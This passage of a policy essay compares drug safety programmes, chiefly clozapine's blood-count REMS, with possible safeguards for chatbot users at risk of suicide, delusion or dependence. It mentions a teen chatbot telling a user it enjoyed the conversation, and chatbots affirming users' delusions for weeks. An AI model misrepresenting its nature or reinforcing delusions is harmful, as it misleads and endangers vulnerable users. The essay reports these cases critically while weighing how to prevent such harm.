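The other obstacle is the number of clinicians required. A clinician who spent ten minutes a week on each user could supervise 240 people in a 40-hour week. At that rate, supervising the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in October 2025 would take more than three million clinicians. Supervising only the 1.2 million or so who show signs of suicidal planning would take 5,000. But the company would first have to find them, and the screening test in the earlier example flags about 9 million people, most of them wrongly. Supervising everyone flagged would take nearly 38,000 clinicians. Supervised use is realistic for people whom a clinic already treats, but it can't cover everyone who might need it.

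Other people could take over parts of the prescriber's role. A parent can approve a teenager's account and set its hours, and a school can choose which chatbot its pupils use. A psychiatrist can ask patients about chatbots as routinely as about alcohol, without any company's permission. Each knows something about the user that the company doesn't, but none of them controls supply, since the user can open another chatbot without them.

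The company comes closest to a pharmacist, because it can refuse to supply the AI. It also earns money from use, as did the opioid manufacturers that paid for safety training while some of them marketed their drugs deceptively.

### Warnings, reminders and lessons for users

Without a professional in between, the company has to inform users directly. Several American states now require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and California forbids names that imply a chatbot holds a licence to practise therapy, as Orrick notes. These rules protect people from being misled about what they are talking to, but it is less clear that they protect people who already know they are talking to an AI.

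The results for opioid training and the mifepristone form are modestly encouraging at best. Isotretinoin patients who became pregnant had done as well on the drug's comprehension questions as those who did not, so a compulsory quiz for new chatbot users would probably not identify those who will come to harm. Knowledge helps most when ignorance causes the danger. A lesson on how chatbots work might well stop someone from trusting an invented drug dose, but it would probably do less for a person who can't stop talking to a chatbot at 3 a.m., because that person usually knows how late it is.

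Delusion is a harder case, because false beliefs about the chatbot are often part of the illness. In the chat logs that Stanford researchers studied, most of the people who had developed delusions believed the chatbot was sentient. A label that reads "this is an AI" does not contradict that belief, and someone convinced that a company is hiding a conscious machine may see the label as part of the cover-up. A reminder could also hurt lonely users without making them safer.

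The chatbot's own replies probably matter more. If a notice at the top of the screen states that the chatbot has no feelings, a reply describing how much it enjoyed the conversation contradicts that notice. Common Sense Media's testers got this kind of reply from ChatGPT for Teens. A company can remove the contradiction by changing the replies, which is likely to do more than making the notice larger.

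A useful warning would also give the size of the risk, as the better mifepristone sheet did. No company can yet do this for suicide, delusion or dependence, because nobody has measured how often chatbots cause them. Until someone does, a warning can at least list specific signs to watch for, such as sleeping less because of long conversations, hiding the conversations from family, or acting on a belief that only the chatbot's replies support. Alosetron patients seem to have benefited from knowing which symptoms meant they should stop taking the drug.

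Reminders to take a break should be tested before anyone relies on them, and a company could do this quickly. It could show the reminder to a random half of the accounts that reach an hour of use, then compare how many people in each half stop within ten minutes. If 10 per cent stopped without a reminder, about 15,000 accounts in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 11 per cent. The company should also count how many of those who stopped came back later that night.

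## Monitoring each user and acting on what is found

A warning helps only people who notice the danger and can still act on it. Some drug programmes therefore test patients repeatedly and change their treatment when a result is bad. For about 35 years, American rules tied the supply of clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, to regular blood tests. The FDA no longer requires proof of the tests but still advises doctors to do them. Companies can also look for signs of distress in chatbot users' conversations, but those signs are much harder to interpret than a blood count.

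### What clozapine does for patients

Clozapine is the only drug that FDA has approved for people with schizophrenia who do not respond to other antipsychotics. They make up between about a fifth and a third of people with the illness. In the trial behind the approval, 30 per cent of such patients given clozapine responded within six weeks, compared with 4 per cent of those given another antipsychotic, according to the briefing that FDA (2024) prepared for its advisers.

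The FDA has also approved clozapine to reduce repeated suicidal behaviour in people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. A randomised trial compared clozapine with olanzapine, another antipsychotic, in 956 patients at high risk. Over two years, 24 per cent of the clozapine group made a significant suicide attempt or entered hospital because of imminent risk, compared with 32 per cent of the olanzapine group, or one person fewer for every 12 or 13 treated. Because this measure combines attempts with hospital admissions, it does not by itself show that fewer people died.

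### The blood count and the rule on supply

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight bacteria. A patient with fewer than 500 per microlitre of blood has severe neutropenia, and an ordinary infection can kill them. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 patients in Finland developed the condition within six months of clozapine being introduced there in 1975, and eight died. Several countries withdrew the drug, and the FDA did not approve it until 1989.

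The American label at first told doctors to interrupt treatment when the count fell below 1,500, and never to restart it after a count below 1,000. In 2015 FDA decided that these limits were too strict and replaced them with the following:

| Neutrophils per microlitre | Most patients | Patients with benign ethnic neutropenia |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 or more | Usual testing schedule | Usual testing schedule |
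| 1,000–1,499 | Continue, with three tests a week | Usual testing schedule |
| 500–999 | Pause if clozapine is the suspected cause | Continue, with three tests a week |
| Below 500 | Pause if clozapine is the suspected cause | Pause if clozapine is the suspected cause |

Benign ethnic neutropenia is a harmless, naturally low neutrophil count that is common among people of African and some Middle Eastern descent. The old limits had kept many people with the condition off clozapine. Since 2015, doctors have also been allowed to continue or restart the drug after a very low count if they judge that the benefit outweighs the risk.

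Patients have a test before treatment, then weekly for six months, every two weeks until the end of the first year, and monthly after that. Under the programme's rules, the doctor reported the results to a central system, and the pharmacist asked that system for authorisation before supplying the drug. The system was meant to check that the doctor and pharmacy were certified, that the patient was enrolled, and that the latest count was recent. The count also had to be acceptable, unless the doctor had justified continuing despite a low one.

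The pregnancy tests in iPLEDGE show whether it is safe to supply the next month's drug. A neutrophil count is used to detect damage that clozapine has already begun to do, so it helps only if doctors find the drop in neutrophils in time and the patient can recover. Recovery is usually quick; in a study of patients treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 81 per cent of those with severe neutropenia had a normal count again within two weeks. The speed of the drop varies more. In another group of patients, it took one or two weeks in some and several months in others, so a monthly test can easily miss a rapid drop.

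### When the danger is greatest

The Veterans Affairs study followed 6,488 people who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. FDA gives these rates for their first continuous period of treatment:

| Time since starting | Cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| First 3 months | 9.6 |
| 3–6 months | 4.1 |
| 6–9 months | 3.6 |
| 9–12 months | 0 |
| 1–5 years | About 1 |
| 5–8 years | 1.9 |

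At these rates, doctors would do about 5,400 weekly tests for each case in the first three months and about 12,000 monthly tests for each case between the first and fifth years.

Experts disagree about how long testing should last. The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology calls new cases negligible after two years. It recommends that doctors follow the label for at least the first year. They may then consider testing less often, and perhaps stopping after two years. In 2022, Chile sharply reduced testing after the first year of treatment, according to *Clozapine Monitoring in the Post-REMS World* (2025). The European Medicines Agency allows yearly tests after two years without neutropenia.

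However, a small monthly risk adds up over a long treatment. FDA (2024) reports that after the Veterans Affairs researchers removed cases with another likely cause, the cumulative risk was 3.7 per 1,000 patients at one year and 9.8 at eight years. For someone who stays on clozapine for eight years, more than half of the risk therefore comes after the first year. Of the four patients who fell ill between the fifth and eighth years, two had recently had their dose raised and two had just started another medicine. Four cases prove little, but they suggest that testing after each change in treatment might be more useful than testing on fixed dates.

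### Did the tests save lives?

By the end of 1986, before monitoring was widespread, doctors worldwide had reported 112 cases of severe neutropenia, of which 35 per cent were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly tests in place, about 3 per cent of 585 cases had been fatal. The FDA concludes that monitoring reduced deaths.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Regular tests also find patients who would have recovered without anyone noticing, which adds survivors to the count, and doctors had become better at treating infections in people with few neutrophils.

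Deaths per patient are a fairer measure. The 1989 label put the risk of severe neutropenia at 1.3 per cent in the first year. If 35 per cent of those cases were fatal, about 4.6 patients in every 1,000 would die. In the Veterans Affairs study, clozapine's effect on neutrophils definitely led to one death and possibly contributed to a second, which is at most 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients. The figure of 4.6 is only a rough estimate, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain unless the tests prevented some deaths. This doesn't show that pharmacists needed to see the results.

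### A rule that FDA never fully enforced

Until 2015, each manufacturer ran its own clozapine programme. FDA then had them merge six programmes into one, and the new system failed at once. Patients lost access to the drug, and callers waited a long time on the telephone. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52 per cent of patients would be refused the drug if the system required a recent blood count. Many of these patients may have had the test without their doctors entering the result. FDA never enforced that requirement in the joint programme. A second new system, introduced in November 2021, interrupted treatment again, and FDA then stopped enforcing the other checks.

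FDA (2024) also corrected its account of the burden. The agency had told its advisers that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year, but it replaced this figure with a count of 64,208 patients who had obtained clozapine through exceptions to the rules over two reporting periods. Neither figure measures how many people went without the drug.

Central reporting also failed to produce reliable data on neutropenia. In the first period after the 2021 change, the number of patients recorded with severe neutropenia rose from 176 to 5,467. The manufacturers found that some people had entered counts in the wrong unit, typing 8 instead of 8,000. Doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 319 patients in one period and 390 in the next, but the programme obtained outcome information for only seven of them across both periods.

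### Three studies of what doctors did

Because FDA could not rely on the programme's records, it commissioned studies that used other data. One used Sentinel, FDA's own system for analysing insurance claims and medical records. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also used insurance claims.

| Study | Testing in the early months of treatment |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 72% of patients treated for at least 13 weeks had 11 or more tests in that time; 14% had none on record |
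| Sentinel | New patients had a median of 3.8 tests a month in 2010–15 and 3.1 in 2020–23, against about four expected |
| Brigham | Patients had a median of 2.1 tests every 30 days, and 63% had one before starting |

Claims miss some tests, particularly those a hospital combines with other services in a single bill, so the true rates were probably higher. Even so, many patients had fewer tests than the label advised. The fall in the Sentinel figures coincided with years of weak enforcement, but also with the pandemic and a change in the mix of insurers. FDA acknowledges that it does not know whether the programme made doctors test more.

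The Brigham researchers also compared 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number of similar people starting olanzapine. *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators* (Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.21 hospital admissions for neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years on clozapine in the first six months, and 0.18 on olanzapine. The clozapine rate was about 12 times as high, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 94. The danger is real, but the clozapine group had only 12 such admissions in those six months.

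### The vote and the end of the programme

On 19 November 2024, FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors to document the counts and pharmacies to check them, and 14 to 1 against compulsory education. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most expected doctors to keep testing, as they already did with other dangerous drugs that had no such programme. Some thought a few tests would be missed but considered untreated schizophrenia the greater danger. The member who wanted to keep the checks suggested limiting them to the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, with an exception where they would block treatment. Neither the vote nor the studies show that this proposal would have failed.

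Several members also thought the programme drew attention away from clozapine's other dangers. ASCP names bowel obstruction and pneumonia as the most common causes of death on the drug, and a neutrophil count doesn't detect either of them.

Patients and carers said the rules had blocked access to clozapine. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* summarises testimony that treatment interruptions had sometimes endangered patients' lives. Stopping suddenly can bring psychosis back, and a patient who restarts must begin at a lower dose to avoid a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Psychiatric News (2024) quotes Sascha Dublin, an adviser who hoped for better support for testing without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

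Doctors who prescribed clozapine were less hostile. In *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a national survey, two-thirds of those who replied thought the programme's good features outweighed the bad, but about 60 per cent had seen frequent delays because of the required tests. The survey left out doctors who didn't prescribe the drug, including any the programme had put off.

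From 24 February 2025, FDA no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025), and it formally ended the programme on 13 June. FDA (2025) explains that doctors now understand the danger better than in 1989 and that the label is enough to manage it, though the agency did not conclude that clozapine had become safer. It also expected ending the programme to improve access.

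| What FDA removed | What FDA kept |
|---|---|
| Enrolment of doctors, pharmacies and patients | Advice to test before treatment and on the same schedule |
| Reports of each patient's count to a central system | Advice to pause or stop treatment when the count is too low |
| The pharmacist's check before supply | The boxed warning, with a new Medication Guide |

### Prescribing since the programme ended

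Preusch and colleagues examined records from January 2024 to May 2026 for 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions rose from an average of 9.86 per 10,000 person-months before March 2025 to 14.99 afterwards. The increase was gradual, perhaps because doctors took time to change their habits.

But the number of new patients fell from 154 a month to 140. The two sets of figures imply that the population used to calculate the rate shrank by about 40 per cent. If the people who disappeared from the records were less ill than those who remained, the rate would have risen even if doctors had changed nothing. The study had no comparison group, so it offers only weak evidence that ending the programme improved access.

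Clozapine remains uncommon. About 7 per cent of the patients in these records had a prescription for it in an average month, up from 6 per cent. Rubio (2026), in *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, blames payment systems that don't cover the extra care clozapine requires.

Preusch and colleagues did not measure blood tests or neutropenia, so their results can't show whether testing has lapsed or more patients have been harmed. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a study by Little and colleagues in which patients' longest gap between tests averaged 88 days. Only one patient developed severe neutropenia, and patients with longer gaps were no more likely to stop treatment. This is mildly reassuring, but one case is too few to show that longer gaps are as safe as shorter ones.

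### Detecting distress and deciding who reads it

A company that hosts a chatbot can check every message without asking the user to do anything. But it has no equivalent of the 500-neutrophil threshold, and most of the people it flags for a rare danger will not be in danger, as the earlier screening example showed. It may also focus on suicide, which people often mention in recognisable words, and miss a delusion that develops over weeks.

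Monitoring protects users only if someone acts on what it finds. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts may be accurate. If someone has ignored the same advice dozens of times, repeating it is unlikely to be enough, and the company should try something else. The clozapine label changes the response as the risk grows, with more tests after a small fall in the neutrophil count and a pause in treatment after a larger one.

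Human reviewers can recognise a novelist or a nurse whom the software has mistaken for a person in crisis. But review may take too long in an emergency, and it exposes private conversations to a stranger. Review makes most sense before a step that affects the user outside the chat, such as a message to a parent. The company can change the chatbot's next reply without waiting for a reviewer.

### Changing the reply

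One way to do this is to move sensitive conversations to another model, as in the system OpenAI announced in September 2025. Another is to correct individual replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this with their simulated patients. In each of 482 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, then continued the conversation once from that reply and once from a calmer version of it.

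After the replacement, the chatbot's next reply was safer. The improvement lasted through the five further exchanges the researchers simulated, but averaged only 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. Correcting one reply evidently helps without making the whole conversation safe. The researchers suggest that companies could check each reply and rewrite dangerous ones before the user sees them. They also warn that reducing one danger can increase another. For example, a more empathetic reply may steer someone away from self-harm but deepen their dependence.

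The researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards that companies add to their consumer products, so the experiment can't show how much rewriting would add to those safeguards. Rewriting, like scoring replies in general, is appealing in practice because a mistake does the user little harm.

### Breaks and crisis lines

A break may help someone who has talked to a chatbot all night and is becoming manic, because lack of sleep can make mania worse. For someone who is suicidal and alone, a break could remove the only conversation they are having, so the chatbot should help them reach someone else before any break begins.

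Most companies start by referring the user to a crisis line. In December 2025 Anthropic described a system that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with Claude and shows a banner with local crisis services. A referral leaves the choice to the user and reveals nothing to anyone else. But it is easy to ignore, and chatbots don't offer it consistently, as Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed. A company can count how many people open the link, but it needs the crisis service's help to learn how many of them spoke to someone.

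### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said a small trained team would review signs of acute distress in a teenager's account linked to a parent's. If the team was concerned, it would contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false and preferred that to staying silent. It did not publish how many alerts were correct or whether they helped.

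An alert to a parent can bring in someone who knows the teenager and lives in the same house. It can't reach parents who haven't linked their accounts, and teenagers who get on badly with their parents are probably the least likely to agree to link them. For some teenagers, a parent is the cause of the distress. An alert could also reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family or warn an abuser that the child has talked about the abuse. Reviewers should therefore be able to withhold an alert and direct the teenager to another adult or a child-protection service.

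Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they know their parents could find out. Suppose that good replies alone prevent harm to 10 of every 100 teenagers who disclose suicidal plans, and that alerts prevent it for another five. Alerts then do more good than harm only if they deter fewer than a third of those teenagers from disclosing. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. A company could deter fewer teenagers by explaining beforehand what triggers an alert, and by alerting parents without sending them the conversation.

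While they are well, adults could name a trusted contact to receive alerts. Much of the objection to parental alerts would not apply, because the adults would have agreed to the alerts and chosen someone likely to help. This is less reliable for delusions, since a person who becomes suspicious of friends may remove the contact just when one is needed. Briefly delaying the removal would give the contact a chance to ask what has changed, but it would also keep an abusive partner on the account for longer.

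Calling the police is a more drastic step. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company may not know where a user is, and an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous. But if someone's life is in immediate danger and no contact responds, doing nothing may be worse.

### Suspending the user

Suspending an account stops the chatbot from doing further harm there, but it can also cut someone off in a crisis. Stopping is not automatically the cautious choice. With clozapine, for example, missed doses can be more dangerous than a missed blood test. Some of the simulated conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues studied became dangerous and then recovered without intervention, and a rule that closed an account at the first bad score would have ended those too.

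Anthropic recognised this danger in August 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations but instructed them not to do so if a user might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else. A suspended user can also move to another chatbot, which has no record of the crisis and may have weaker protections.

The case for suspending an account is stronger when the conversation itself sustains the harm, as it may when a chatbot has affirmed a user's delusion for weeks. Even then, a company can first try the narrower step of closing that conversation and starting a new one without the earlier messages or stored memories, so that the chatbot no longer has the shared story to build on. The user can paste the story back in, but the chatbot may be more likely to question it in a new conversation. If the company does suspend the account, it should still give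 the user a way to reach crisis services and a person who can review the decision.

### Privacy

The clozapine register held a patient's blood counts and a few facts about treatment, but a chatbot's records may contain someone's affairs, debts, illnesses and thoughts of suicide, along with details about other people who never agreed to monitoring. An employee could misuse these records, a court could order the company to produce them, and a buyer could acquire them if the company failed. People may also censor themselves because they know software scans their messages, even if it never sends an alert.

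Companies that host chatbots already process every message to answer it, so an automatic check intrudes less than it would on a private telephone call. But they don't need to keep a list of suicidal users to answer messages. They could use the result of the check to change the reply and then delete it, keeping a record only when they need one to recognise a pattern over several days. They could show reviewers only the few relevant messages instead of the whole history, and let users see when someone has read their conversation.

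FDA's decision on clozapine supports this kind of restraint. The agency kept the test, which helps the patient, but dropped the central record because it could not show that the record made patients safer. A company can likewise respond to users' distress without reporting them to a central register. Inspectors could check the company's system with simulated patients instead of real people's conversations.

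A company can avoid the need for such records by making the chatbot safer for everyone, for example by training it to question grandiose beliefs and encourage contact with other people. These changes also protect people who hide their distress, but they provide no way to alert a parent whose child is in immediate danger. Because everyone gets the same treatment, there can be no false alarms, so a company can reasonably make these changes first and reserve alerts and suspension for the few cases in which a safer reply is not enough.

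## Collecting reports of harm and testing whether the programme works

A company that trains its chatbot to give safer replies still has to find out whether fewer users come to harm. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. They are fairly good at discovering that a drug injures people but much worse at showing that a safety programme has reduced the injuries.

### How drug harms come to light

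Drug trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no such case. Regulators therefore rely on pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of evidence after launch.

In the United States, anyone can send the FDA an adverse event report, which describes harm that followed use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers must report the harm they learn about, within 15 days if it is serious and the label doesn't already list it.

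These reports can give an early warning, as they did with alosetron, but they can't show how common a harm is. Many harms go unreported, and people report more when a drug is in the news. If the number of cases stays the same but doctors report 5 per cent of them one year and 10 per cent the next, the number of reports doubles. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

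Analysts partly get around this by comparing reports about one product with reports about others. Suppose that delusions appear in 30 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot (3 per cent) and 200 of 20,000 reports about all the others (1 per cent). Delusions are then three times as common in reports about the first chatbot, which is a reason to investigate it. The chatbot may be more dangerous, or a newspaper story about it may have prompted more people to report delusions.

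A registry lists everyone who takes the drug, so it can be used to calculate how often patients are harmed, but only if staff find out what happened to them, which the clozapine programme seldom did. Insurance records don't depend on this follow-up, because clinics file claims to get paid. These records showed that thousands of patients without opioid tolerance were receiving fentanyl. *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* used claims to check on bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs that can damage the liver, and found that doctors and patients might not be fully following the monthly liver testing rule. Claims show which services people received but seldom why, and they omit anything nobody billed for.

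A chatbot company's logs show who used the chatbot and how, but not who later went to hospital, and hospital records often don't show whether a patient used a chatbot. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of the available knowledge comes from short studies or from the companies, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies.

Researchers can also ask users for their records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew health conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people donated. An AI judge rated about one in five of these conversations as high-risk, and more than half of the users in each country had received at least one high-risk reply. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although people may have brought harder questions to the newer models. Donated histories let outsiders estimate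 how often replies are risky without relying on the company's figures. But the donors were paid online workers, and a risky reply may not have injured the user.

### Two reviews of REMS as a whole

The Office of Inspector General at the health department (HHS) published the first broad check on REMS, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*, in 2013. It reported that FDA approved 199 programmes between 2008 and 2011. The office examined the most recent company assessments for 49 of them, along with FDA's conclusions about each.

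| FDA's conclusion | All 49 programmes | The 19 with elements to assure safe use |
|---|---|---|
| The programme met all its goals | 7 | 1 |
| It did not meet all its goals | 21 | 8 |
| FDA could not tell | 17 | 8 |
| FDA stated no conclusion | 4 | 2 |

Missing evidence was nearly as common as bad results. Of the 49 assessments, 23 left out information FDA had asked for, and FDA had no power to penalise the omission. Five times FDA could not reach a conclusion because it doubted the quality of the surveys, yet its assessment plans had never specified how many people a manufacturer should survey. Where the office could compare successive assessments, 19 of the 22 deficiencies FDA had noted in the earlier ones reappeared in the later ones.

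Whether a programme met its goals did not necessarily show whether it prevented injuries. When FDA found that a programme had failed, it was usually because patients or prescribers did not know enough about the risks. The law also required FDA to evaluate the strictest elements of at least one drug's programme every year. By the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin, and it lacked figures on the drug's use before the programme.

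The evidence was little better four years later, when *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)* (Boudes, 2017) reviewed 42 programmes with elements to assure safe use and found no public data showing that they had made drugs safer. Five published studies came closest, and manufacturers took part in at least three of them. In one, people who took a course on opioid prescribing answered 60 per cent of questions correctly before it and 84 per cent immediately afterwards, but a smaller group tested two months later scored 69 per cent. Another concluded that lenalidomide's programme had prevented fetal exposure because nobody had reported a pregnancy, although, as with thalidomide, few pregnancies were likely even without the programme.

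Boudes looked for public evidence, and its absence does not prove that the programmes failed. Manufacturers send their assessments to FDA, and outsiders rarely see them. If FDA had published the fentanyl assessments as they arrived, other researchers might have warned of problems years earlier.

Boudes also found that four drugs for the same lung disease shared a risk of birth defects, yet each had its own programme. This duplicates paperwork and splits the records of a rare harm into four small sets. By January 2021, 51 drugs or drug classes had programmes with elements to assure safe use, but *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* still judged that researchers knew little about whether these programmes led to safer use or better health.

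### FDA's logic model

FDA's main answer to this criticism is the logic model, a planning chart that links each thing a programme does to the change it should bring about, so that evaluators can measure every link. In 2018 FDA tried out three existing frameworks from public-health research on its REMS assessments. Toyserkani and colleagues explain that the assessments turned out to need more measures of patients' health, one primary measure to settle whether the programme was meeting its goal, and a way to tell when the programme had become part of ordinary medical practice, so that FDA could end the requirement. None of the three frameworks covered design, operation and evaluation together, so FDA built its own and published it as draft guidance in May 2024.

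The table applies its steps to isotretinoin and to a possible chatbot safeguard. Both sets of entries are illustrations, not FDA's own.

| Step | Isotretinoin | Crisis referrals by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Some patients start the drug while pregnant or conceive while taking it | Some suicidal users talk only to the chatbot |
| Goal | No exposed pregnancies | Fewer suicide attempts |
| Inputs | A central database, trained staff | Detection software, an agreement with a crisis service |
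| Activities | Monthly tests and counselling | The chatbot offers to connect the user to a person |
| Outputs | Share of supplies that follow a negative test | Share of dangerous conversations in which the offer appears |
| Outcomes | Share of patients who use reliable contraception | Share of those users who speak to someone |
| Impact | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses | Suicide attempts per million users |

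The chart makes it easier to find the weakest step. Under iPLEDGE the outputs are excellent and the weakest step is contraception, so a stricter pharmacy check would achieve little. Similarly, if a chatbot offered help in 98 per cent of the right conversations but hardly anyone accepted, the company should change the offer before spending more on detection.

Some things have improved since 2013. Congress changed the law in 2012 so that every assessment must address each of the programme's goals. FDA has also looked beyond manufacturers' surveys, most fully when it commissioned three outside studies of clozapine. But the logic model is advice that companies may ignore, and the statute still doesn't specify how they should measure success. The programmes have also become harder to evaluate. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, a study of assessment plans from 2014 to 2018, found that 51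 of 61 active programmes combined measures at several levels. If such a programme works, it can be hard to tell which measures are responsible.

### Why effects are hard to see

Even a well-planned evaluation can fail because grave harms are rare. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size, one with a harm rate of *p*<sub>1</sub> and the other, under a new safeguard, with a rate of *p*<sub>2</sub>. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

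*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the safeguard makes no difference. The 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last term has the largest effect, because halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of people required.

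The first row below uses the isotretinoin rates from Kaiser Permanente. The other rows use invented rates for a chatbot safeguard that halves the harm the chatbot causes over the study period.

| Comparison | Rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin under the old and new programmes | 3.11 and 2.67 per 1,000 courses | 234,000 courses |
| Chatbot harm, every case counted | 100 and 50 per million users | 471,000 users |
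| Chatbot harm, one case in ten counted | 10 and 5 per million | 4.7 million |
| Chatbot harm, plus 1,000 similar cases per million with other causes | 1,100 and 1,050 per million | 6.7 million |
| Only users at high risk | 10,000 and 5,000 per million | 4,700 |

Kaiser's study included 9,912 courses over four years. At that pace, Kaiser would have needed almost 190 years to collect enough courses. The United States treats enough women to reach that number in a little over three years, but iPLEDGE replaced the older programme everywhere, so no comparison group remained.

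For suicide attempts, the fourth row is the most realistic, because researchers can't reliably pick out the attempts the chatbot caused and have to count every attempt. Halving the chatbot's contribution then removes only 50 cases out of 1,100, and the study needs about 14 times as many people as it would if every case came from the chatbot.

A trial can be smaller if it includes only users at high risk. If a company tested a safeguard only among people whose messages showed signs of suicidal planning, and 1 per cent of them would come to harm without it, fewer than 10,000 participants would be enough. The trial would not show whether the safeguard helps people who hide their distress. It would also have to follow participants closely, because with only about 47 cases expected without the safeguard and 23 with it, missing a few could change the result.

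### What a chatbot company could test

ChatGPT has far more users than any row of the table requires, and OpenAI can decide which of them receive a new safeguard. It could give the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of accounts and leave the rest with the existing protection. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so a later difference in harm would be hard to attribute to anything but the safeguard. FDA seldom gets this kind of evidence because it normally imposes a programme on everyone who uses a drug.

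If the company has already decided to give everyone the safeguard, it can still stagger the launch. It might divide accounts at random into four groups and give the safeguard to one more group each month. In the second month, half of the users would have it and half would not. A new model or a widely reported death would affect both halves, so the comparison would remain fair. Common Sense Media's tests before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens could not rule out a change in the underlying model. A staggered launch would have allowed testers to compare the two versions on the same day.

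The company would have to count harm among everyone it assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise, an age gate that drove suicidal teenagers to a more dangerous service would seem to have protected them. The company would therefore need to learn what happens outside the conversation, for example by surveying a random sample of users or by having an independent body link its records to the medical records of users who consent. A company that measures only its chatbot's replies can learn much faster, but it has to assume that better replies lead to less harm.

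A company should compare a new safeguard with the best existing one, and only where informed people disagree about which is better. It would be wrong to take crisis referrals away from half of its suicidal users to see how many more of them die. Parental alerts are suitable for testing because they could bring help to teenagers but could also discourage them from confiding in the chatbot. An independent committee should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the test.

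Consent is a harder problem. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University drew wide criticism when they published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test the effect on their mood. Those users had accepted Facebook's general terms but had not knowingly joined a study. Asking for specific consent is fairer, although people in a crisis may be the least likely to give it. A company could ask users while they are well, and require a parent's permission for minors.

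Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid these tests. A successful safeguard may reduce the time people spend with the chatbot, and a test that reveals harm may become evidence in a lawsuit. A company could choose an easy measure or publish only the results it likes. Both would be harder if it registered the main outcome beforehand, let outside researchers analyse the data and committed to publishing whatever they found.

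### Reporting harm from AI

A trial can test only for harms that someone has thought of, so regulators also need a way to hear about unexpected ones. In Britain, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. The scheme also covers medical devices, including some software, but not normally general-purpose chatbots that nobody sells as a treatment. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that recognising AI-associated psychosis as a condition could help regulators such as the MHRA log mental-health harms from AI, much as they log the side effects of drugs. Extending the Yellow Card scheme would be a natural way to do this, since doctors already know how to use it.

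A report about a chatbot would need some details that a drug report doesn't, most importantly the model version, because a company can replace a model overnight. A report about GPT-4o from 26 April 2025, for example, would concern an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The report should also cover how long the person used the chatbot each day, whether they were sleeping, and what drugs they were taking. Some people might agree to attach the conversation, which would give investigators far better evidence than a doctor's summary of it.

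The main public records of AI harms currently come from the news. The AI Incident Database catalogues reported harms from all kinds of AI and has numbered nearly 1,700 incidents, including a recent one in which a police officer used licence-plate readers to track a woman. The OECD runs a similar monitor to give policymakers evidence. Both depend on what journalists choose to cover, and journalists may write dozens of articles about a teenager's death but probably none about someone who slowly gives up their friends for a chatbot.

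*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such incomplete data. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately and classifies the trend.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
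| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: target the people still at risk | Receding: continue as before |

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst declines to classify the trend at all.

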